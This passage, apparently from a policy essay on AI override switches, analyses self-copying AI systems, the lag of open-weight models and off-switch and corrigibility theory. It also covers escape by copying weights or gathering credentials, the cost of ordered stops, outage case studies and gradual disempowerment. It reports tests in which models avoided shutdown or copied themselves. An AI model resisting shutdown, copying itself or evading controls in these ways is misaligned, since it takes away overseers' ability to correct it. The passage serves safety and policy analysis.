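To have a 90% chance of finding all the copies, officials would need a 99.5% chance of finding each one. A single surviving copy could also make more. Qu and colleagues describe this as a race in which a system persists if it starts new copies faster than others remove them. If a system has 40 copies and adds three a day, officials who remove five a day will remove the last one after 20 days. If it adds six a day, the number of copies keeps growing. Officials who need a separate court order for each server would probably be too slow.

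But a copy on one server is much weaker than the original system on a large cluster, because it can do less work at once and can't train a frontier-sized successor. Ball points out that computing costs money, which he calls the only limit on copying that is inherent to AI. An override that kept a system out of every large data centre would leave some copies running, but would greatly reduce what they could do together. That may be enough against a danger that depends on scale, such as a swarm of hundreds of agents, but not if a single copy could help someone make a weapon.

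### Models that anyone can download

Nobody can recall an open-weight model. A website can remove the file, but anyone who has already downloaded it can still run it, including on older chips without a switch. An override could cover companies that host such models for customers, which would cut off many people who don't own a suitable server, but not those who do.

The remaining protection is that these open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, found in May 2026 that the lag had averaged four months since January. The gap on its index of general capability was 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For cyber capabilities, which matter more for an attack like the one in July, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at 6 to 7 months in October.

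Open models may lag closed ones by more than the four months Epoch's general index shows. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If the same correction applied to Epoch's index, the lag would be nearly eight months.

A lag of this length limits what an override can achieve. Suppose officials stop a frontier system because it is unusually good at breaking into computers. A model with similar skills will probably be available to download within about half a year, so the stop gives defenders that long to repair their software. Attackers already get real help from open-weight models. Epoch AI reported in October that one of them, GLM-5.3, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the updates.

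Running a capable model also takes less hardware over time. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less before. A model that needs a server today may therefore have an equal that runs on a home computer in about a year. Ball doubts that banning open-weight models would help, and suggests that people might need more such models to defend themselves. His argument is weaker for dangers where attack is much easier than defence.

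### The off-switch game

Copies would be less of a problem if AI systems had no reason to make them. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes conditions under which a machine would do best by leaving its off switch alone.

Their game has one robot and one person. The robot is considering an action but doesn't know whether it would benefit the person. It can act without asking, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the person can let it continue or switch it off. The robot's only goal is to benefit the person, so being off has a value of 0 and is not a loss in itself.

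Suppose that the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once gives an average of

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.

A person who never makes mistakes would allow the action when it was good and stop it when it was bad. Waiting for that person gives

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The robot does better by waiting, because the person knows something it doesn't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the person always chooses well, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

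Real people make mistakes. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, some good actions don't happen and some bad ones do. Waiting is then worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e.

This equals 2 when e is 0.4. If the person is wrong more than 40% of the time, the robot serves that person better by bypassing the switch.

The robot's confidence matters just as much. The table repeats the calculation for robots that are surer the action is good.

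| Robot's confidence | Acting at once | Waiting for a perfect person | Human error rate at which waiting stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

In this example, the robot does better by waiting only if the person is wrong less often than the robot expects to be. A robot that is 99% sure it is right would override anyone who made mistakes more than 1% of the time, even if its confidence was misplaced. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly concludes that, when people make mistakes, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what they want.

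The flat error rate is a simplification, since Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people err more often when little is at stake, which makes waiting more attractive for important decisions. They also accept that a robot should sometimes ignore its passenger, such as a toddler riding to preschool in a self-driving car. They warn designers against making a robot as uncertain as possible about what people want, because a robot with no idea of that is useless.

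Another limit is that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information in the game. A robot with another source might disable the switch, consult that source, and then decide for itself.

### A system with the wrong objective

The game assumes that the robot is trying to benefit the person and is uncertain only about how to do so. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, had already explained why uncertainty is not enough. They imagine a system built to maximise people's inner satisfaction. Its programmers expect to correct it by expressing displeasure. The system might investigate whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging them, because it would be uncertain about which drug to use but not about its mistaken goal.

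They also consider rewarding a system for shutting down, and prove that a reward that is too small or too large creates a bad incentive. Suppose a system expects 10 points from continuing its work. A shutdown reward of 4 gives it a reason to keep people from pressing the shutdown button, while a reward of 15 gives it a reason to get the button pressed, perhaps by doing something alarming. Only a reward that exactly matches the value of continuing removes both incentives.

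*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017), a direct reply to the off-switch game, shows that even a system with an exactly matched reward will avoid its off button if doing so brings some tiny benefit, such as reusing the button's parts. According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal paper on halting AI agents, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) argue for a more drastic remedy in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, which is to make the penalty for evading shutdown infinitely larger than anything the task can offer. But the programmers would still have to build that penalty in without a mistake.

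Carey examines what happens when they do make one. In his example, a programming error reverses a sign in the robot's objective 10% of the time. In half of those cases, or 5% overall, the robot does something that costs the person 50 points. This lowers the average by

0.05 × 50 = 2.5 points,

while the most the person could gain is 2. The next table shows the best average result the person can achieve under different arrangements.

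| Arrangement | Best average result |
|---|---|
| The robot decides whether to obey a shutdown order | below 0 |
| The robot has to obey | 0.9 |
| The robot has to obey, but can avoid situations where the order would reach it | below 0 |
| As above, with a large reward for shutting down | 0 |

A faulty robot that can choose whether to obey ignores an order to shut down, because the order can't correct a wrong objective. Forcing the robot to obey makes the game worth playing again, because the person gets 1 point when the robot works properly and 0 when it doesn't. If the reward for shutting down is large, even a properly working robot shuts itself down and does nothing useful.

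Carey concludes that the off-switch theorems are "no substitute for a working shutdown button". He recommends a small module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that works even if the programmers have made serious mistakes elsewhere. He doesn't rule out including such a module in a value-learning system.

### Thornley's theorems and an objection

Carey's example depends on a particular error. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) asks more generally which agents would interfere with a shutdown button, and proves three theorems. When he says agents "want" something, he means it as shorthand for how they act.

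According to the first theorem, an agent that prefers its button to stay unpressed will try to prevent people from pressing it, and one that prefers it pressed will try to get it pressed. Among other conditions, the theorem assumes that the agent thinks at least one step ahead and doesn't object to tampering with the button in itself. Developers could try to train the agent to object, but Thornley doubts they could be sure the objection was strong and general enough.

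The second theorem suggests that useful agents will usually have such a preference. Thornley imagines an agent that discovers between zero and five facts in either a short run or a long one. Between runs of the same length, it prefers the one with more facts. There are 6 × 6 = 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. If the agent's preferences are consistent and it can compare any two outcomes, each short run can be as good as at most one long run. So the agent can be neutral about at most 6 pairs and must prefer one run to the other in at least 30. Since the button determines how long the run lasts, the agent will often care whether it is pressed.

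The third theorem is that an agent willing to give up something now for a larger gain later will, in some cases, also give up something now to influence the shutdown button later. The more patient the agent is, the more it will sacrifice. This is a problem for developers because patience and clear preferences are much of what makes an agent useful.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that these results don't establish that a catastrophe is hard to prevent. The results describe what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to stop. An urgent request to stop is evidence that continuing could be disastrous, and an agent with any regard for human wishes might then prefer to shut down. Ruling this out would require showing that the agent would be badly confused or almost indifferent to people, a much stronger claim than that its goals are imperfect.

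In tests, some models have avoided shutdown or copied themselves, but Thorstad considers the shutdown evidence far too limited to predict what would happen in a catastrophe.

One method trains agents to have no preference between shorter and longer runs, which removes a reason to resist being stopped. Thorstad also warns that these agents pass up good opportunities that take longer, and shows that the loss can be arbitrarily large.

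His objection is a good reason not to assume that every capable system will resist its operators, but it is a weaker argument against having an override. The hopeful case depends on the system treating a request as evidence about what people need, and Carey's faulty robot does not. An override is for systems whose regard for people has failed, however few they turn out to be.

### What a physical override adds

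A breaker changes what a system must be able to do in order to disobey, but gives it no new reason to obey. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of betrayal. The AI could still misbehave, but it would have to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. For a power cut, the equivalents are the backup supply, the breaker and whoever holds it. A system could also escape by copying its weights elsewhere, without taking control of any of the three.

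Thornley gives the example of MuZero, a DeepMind game-playing program that can't prevent anyone from turning it off. Whether MuZero shuts down depends only on what people want, but if an agent can interfere with its switch, shutdown also depends on the agent's preferences. An override should aim to put a powerful agent in MuZero's position. A hand-operated breaker in a building the agent can't influence brings it closer to that, at least at that site.

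The barrier doesn't have to be perfect to be worthwhile. In Carey's example, forced obedience is worth 0.9 points on average, and a faulty robot that always escapes costs about 2.5. If it escapes with probability r, the result is roughly

0.9 − 2.5r,

which stays positive as long as r is below 0.36. The exact limit depends on his invented numbers. If the possible loss were 5,000 points instead of 50, the chance of escape would have to be below 0.4%. An override that fails one time in five might be well worth having against an expensive cyberattack, but nobody should rely on it to make an extremely dangerous system safe to run.

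A system that plans ahead and has a reason to resist shutdown would prepare before anyone tried to stop it, by gathering credentials or moving its weights. Limits on outgoing data and checks on who can load the weights therefore have to be in place before the system is powerful enough to get around them. The override holder also needs permission to act on nothing more than signs of copying, before the copies have spread.

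Soares and colleagues would object to relying on such barriers at all. They call it "unwise to build a system that wants to resist its creators but cannot", because a system smarter than its designers may find a way past limits they thought were solid. That is a strong reason not to treat an override as permission to build such a system. But developers can't yet verify that a system has no wish to resist, so some may unknowingly build one that does.

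## Bearing the cost of a stop

An override that could contain a resisting system would still be useless if its holder were too afraid to use it. Critics argue that by the time a system is dangerous enough to justify stopping it, too many people will need it. The strength of this objection depends on how many people rely on the system and what alternatives they have.

Whoever orders a stop could also be blamed even if it succeeds, because a successful stop could look exactly like a false alarm. People would see the cancelled operations and failed payments, but not the catastrophe that the stop had prevented.

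### How dependence grows

Within three years of its launch in November 2022, ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of weekly users. A Microsoft survey in 2024 suggested that three-quarters of knowledge workers already used language models at work. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) cite both figures in *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*. To study what happens when people lose access to language models, they asked heavy users in South Korea to go without them for four working days and keep a diary, and analysed the records of ten people.

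The participants postponed tasks, accepted lower standards in their writing and underestimated how long work would take. All ten said that relying on the models had held back their skills. One student had never done a coding task without ChatGPT and said she would have refused to join the study in a week when she had a coding assignment. But some participants asked other people for help and found them more useful than the models, and several gained a clearer understanding of their own work.

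The study can't show how common these problems are, because it had only ten participants, six of them students, and the researchers chose them for their heavy use. The participants also knew that the models would be back in four days, so it made sense to postpone work, which would be a poor response to a stop with no end date.

The number of users is a poor measure of how much damage a stop would do. Someone who polishes emails with a chatbot would lose a convenience, while a company whose customer service runs on the same model might have to close its help desk. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) examine the use of frontier models to defend critical infrastructure against hackers. They consider dependence on the models more a future problem than a present one, because most successful break-ins still exploit basic security failings, but they expect it to grow as the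 models improve.

Concentration raises the cost of each stop because customers have fewer places to go. Suppose that one provider does 50% of the world's AI work, and that its rivals do the rest and can each take on 20% more than they do now. If the large provider stops, the rivals can absorb

0.20 × 50 = 10 points

of the 50 it was carrying, so four-fifths of the displaced work has nowhere to go. If ten providers each did 10% of the work, stopping one would displace 10 points and the other nine could absorb 18. The numbers are invented, and real customers can't always switch quickly, but they show that a stop aimed at a dominant provider costs more than its market share suggests.

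### A rule for when to stop

A simple rule is to stop a system when the probability of catastrophe, multiplied by the harm it would do, exceeds the cost of stopping:

p × H > C.

A stop is worth its cost if the probability of catastrophe when the system keeps running is greater than the cost of the stop divided by the harm the catastrophe would cause. In an illustrative case where the harm would be $1 trillion, a stop costing $10 billion is justified if the probability is above 1%, and a stop costing $200 billion is justified only if it is above 20%.

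*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) provides a less arbitrary figure for the harm. It estimates that if AI systems that manage electricity caused severe blackouts in the United States and the European Union, leaving between 5% and 15% of demand unmet for three months, the damage would be $2.26 trillion. The table adds that estimate and a much larger catastrophe to the example.

| Harm if the catastrophe happens | Break-even probability for a $10 billion stop | Break-even probability for a $200 billion stop |
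|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | 1% | 20% |
| $2.26 trillion | 0.44% | 8.8% |
| $100 trillion | 0.01% | 0.2% |

The rule assumes that the stop works. If the stop has only a 50% chance of preventing the catastrophe, every probability in the table doubles, and the $200 billion stop in the first row is justified only if the chance of catastrophe is at least 40%. The holder of an unreliable override therefore has less reason to use it.

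If a holder follows the rule and stops a system whenever the probability of catastrophe is just over 1%, about 99 of every 100 stops will turn out to have been unnecessary. At $10 billion each, 100 stops cost $1 trillion, the same as the one catastrophe they would prevent, so the policy roughly breaks even. But few officials would keep their jobs after ten false alarms, and firms might start ignoring or resisting orders well before the hundredth.

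The rule also works badly for irreversible harm. People can restart a system they stopped by mistake, but they can't undo a catastrophe that kills millions or permanently ends human control. Entering a very large figure for H, as in the last row of the table, makes the answer depend on whether the probability is nearer to 0.01% or 1%, and nobody can estimate such small probabilities that precisely. A safer approach is to give extra weight to keeping options open, which favours a short stop while people investigate.

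The rule adds up losses without regard to who bears them. In the blackout scenario, governments pull AI out of critical infrastructure, and the decline in public services fuels unrest. The people who lose those services may not be the ones who gained most from AI. When the US order took Anthropic's models offline in June, businesses and government users in allied countries had no contractual remedy, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. A holder may order a stop too readily if accountable only to the people it protects, or wait too long if accountable only to those who bear the losses. Compensating hospitals and small firms would make a justified order easier to give, though it would not change the total loss.

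### What sudden outages cost

Large software and cloud failures give some idea of what C might be. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Parametrix, a company that insures against cloud outages, put the direct losses of the largest American companies at $5.4 billion, not counting Microsoft. The example's $10 billion is therefore a plausible cost for a short, severe disruption, while $200 billion would be far above that.

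CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many computers had to be repaired by hand before they could restart. On 20 October 2025 Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud company, had a fault in the system that directs traffic to one of its databases in Virginia. Engineers fixed the fault in under three hours, but by then other services that relied on the database had backlogs and failures of their own.

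ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had a comparable failure on the morning of 3 September 2026. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that OpenAI traced its part to a routing error that lasted from about 7:43 to 8:17 Pacific time. Reports differ on whether OpenAI considered the wider problem solved at 9:15 or 9:55.

| Event | Time to correct the original fault | Time until service was mostly or fully back |
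|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | 78 minutes | 6 days for 97% of computers |
| AWS, October 2025 | under 3 hours | about 15 hours |
| ChatGPT, September 2026 | 34 minutes | 1.5 to 2.2 hours |

In all three cases, recovery took much longer than correcting the fault. If someone orders a stop by mistake and cancels it an hour later, the disruption will probably last longer than that. Restarting an AI service should be more like the AWS recovery than the CrowdStrike one, because the operator can restore the service centrally without visiting each customer's computer.

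Preparation also affected the cost. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days after the CrowdStrike failure and estimated its losses at about $500 million. Rival airlines that received the same faulty update recovered sooner.

The September failure is the best evidence on concentration. International Business Times Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports* reports that the coding tool Cursor, which uses models from several companies, blamed its problems on Grok and Claude. Grok failed because its maker, SpaceXAI, had an outage at its Memphis data centre. According to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026), the company also apologised to other firms that use its computing but did not name them. Anthropic, which makes Claude, rents capacity from SpaceXAI, and Claude's problems began at about the same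 time as Grok's.

Nobody has confirmed a common cause. Users speculated that people who lost Grok and Claude had moved to ChatGPT and overloaded it, but OpenAI's routing error would explain much of ChatGPT's failure without any surge. Whatever the cause, a customer who paid for all three competing services could have lost them at the same time that morning.

### An outage that somebody orders

During an ordinary outage, everyone is trying to restore the service. An ordered stop lasts until somebody decides the system is safe, and gathering the evidence for that decision may take weeks. People can postpone work for an afternoon, but after a month they will have missed deadlines and lost customers.

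An order can also spare some users. Officials could stop new agents first, leave an older model running or give hospitals an hour's warning, none of which is possible in an accident. But a stop covering every system above some capability level would also remove the alternatives customers would normally switch to.

Italy provides the closest thing to a measured example. At the end of March 2023, its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two business days and then recovered, while use of tools to bypass the block rose.

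The economists later replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which covers more than 36,000 programmers and reports more mixed results. Less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better work without ChatGPT, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. *Beyond Code* (2025) describes an analysis of the ban that found no significant overall change in output, although programmers resolved fewer reported problems.

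The stop also had costs outside programming. Stock prices became less informative for people without other sources of analysis, according to WashU Olin's *A cautionary tale* (2023). The gap between the prices buyers offered and sellers asked for shares widened, most of all for companies that few analysts and large investors followed.

These results are mildly encouraging about how disruptive a stop would be, but they date from when ChatGPT was only four months old and wrote code mainly when someone asked it to. A company that has since handed whole tasks to agents would probably find a four-week block much harder. The block was also easy to evade, which limited the disruption but would be a serious flaw in an override.

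### Losing control without a revolt

Dependence might also weaken human control without any single dangerous incident. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials willing to carry out orders. People also exert deliberate control through voting and consumer choice, but much of their influence comes from being needed.

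If AI replaces people in these roles, the need for them declines, even if no AI system disobeys anyone. A firm that keeps people closely involved in its decisions may lose to a competitor that lets AI decide faster. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI companies has less reason to care what citizens want, as is already the case in some states funded mainly by oil.

People may also be unable to use one institution to protect another. If a government taxed AI companies and distributed the money to people who had lost their jobs, those people would depend on the government while paying little towards it. This would solve an economic problem but reduce their political leverage. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

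This argument is difficult for supporters of an override because the process never produces an obvious moment to use one. Meanwhile the cost of a stop keeps rising. Suppose that stopping a system costs $10 billion this year, that the cost doubles annually, and that the possible harm stays at $1 trillion. The break-even probability is 1% now and 32% in five years. In seven years the stop costs

$10 billion × 2⁷ = $1.28 trillion,

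which is more than the catastrophe, so no probability would justify it. The possible harm would probably grow too as people came to rely on the system, which would slow the change. Still, a switch in perfect working order could become unusable just because customers kept signing up.

The same problem can arise within a single organisation, which may keep the authority to shut a system down but have no acceptable way to operate without it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, the October 2026 failure-mode analysis, attributes this to delegation, through which people lose the knowledge and resources they need to work without the system. The analysis is conceptual and has no data on how many organisations are in this position. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that organisations can reach it when firms and workers stop investing in a skill because they expect AI to take it over. Organisations can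 therefore lose the skill before AI is ready to replace it.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, replies that such scenarios leave out resistance. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it, and depict a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. People interpret new technologies, organise against them and sometimes refuse to use them. He compares this to a bank run, in which customers' beliefs affect the bank whether or not those beliefs are true.

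Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of this objection, answering that people would not necessarily notice the process and coordinate to stop it. Apparent prosperity could hide the loss of influence, and companies that profit from AI would use their money to influence governments and public opinion. Jedlička is right that this outcome isn't inevitable, though his historical comparisons can't show which side would win. If he is right to expect conflict, that conflict could also lead to a sudden demand to switch AI off after years of growing dependence, when a stop would be most expensive.

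The failure-mode analysis gives a more practical answer. Organisations can keep people who know how to do the work, maintain alternatives that don't depend on the AI system, and test switching to them. They can then check whether they have kept control.

### Keeping a stop affordable

Slowing a system, whether by throttling its chips or limiting what its agents may do, gives the holder something cheaper to order. Suppose that a full stop costs $200 billion and removes all of the risk, while a slowdown costs $20 billion and removes half of it. With $1 trillion at stake, the slowdown is worthwhile when

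0.5 × p × $1 trillion > $20 billion,

or above a probability of 4%. The full stop would have needed 20% if it had been the only choice. It becomes better than the slowdown only above 36%, because it costs another $180 billion to remove the other half of the risk. A holder with both options could act much earlier.

Firms can set up their own networks so that they can stop one misbehaving group of AI agents without losing all of them. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* quotes advice to divide agents into local groups, give each agent its own identity, and issue credentials that expire. Cloud services already offer the necessary controls, but the people recommending this approach work for security companies and cite no tests of how much disruption it avoids.

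The most common recommendation is to keep spare capacity with another provider. In ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*, an analyst at the research company Forrester advises firms to use several models and to find out which infrastructure each one runs on. The events of 3 September support the second recommendation at least as strongly as the first. A backup contract helps little if both services run in the same building, or if everyone else switches to the backup at once.

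Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that countries also keep open-weight models that they can run themselves. These would keep working if a foreign provider went offline, though at lower quality. But each backup model is another AI system that somebody may one day need to stop, which makes safety harder. Falling back on ordinary software or people avoids this problem.

During the CrowdStrike failure, manual fallbacks kept the most important work going, though much more slowly. Some airlines wrote boarding passes by hand, and hospitals postponed non-urgent procedures so that staff could concentrate on urgent ones. These methods worked because staff still remembered how to work by hand or could learn quickly, an ability that Oh and colleagues' participants feared they were losing. A hospital needs enough trained people on each shift to cover the tasks that can't wait, but it doesn't need to preserve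 every old skill.

Few organisations seem ready to stop even their own agents. ITPro cites a 2026 survey of 459 security and compliance professionals, in which 79% said their organisation had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. Kiteworks, the company behind the survey, sells data-security software and so has an interest in making the problem look serious, but even the 60% it had predicted would be a poor result. ITPro also warns that smaller firms may be more exposed, because they are likely to depend on the same few models and have less money for alternatives.

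Other industries test their backups by deliberately causing failures. For more than a decade Netflix has used a program called Chaos Monkey, which switches off the company's servers at random during working hours so that engineers have to build services that survive the loss. An AI drill could start with one department working without its model for an hour and grow to a regional exercise in which hospitals, banks and a grid operator lost the same provider for a day. Running the drills at quiet times, with staff ready to restore the service, would limit the harm from them.

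Drills cost money every year, whereas a stop may never come. Suppose that national drills and fallbacks cost $1 billion a year and would reduce the cost of a stop from $200 billion to $50 billion. If the chance of needing a stop in any year is 2%, the expected saving is

0.02 × $150 billion = $3 billion,

three times the expense. The break-even probability for ordering a stop would also fall from 20% to 5% with $1 trillion at stake. All of these numbers are guesses, but regular drills would provide a measured figure for the cost of a stop, so an official would not have to estimate it for the first time during an emergency.
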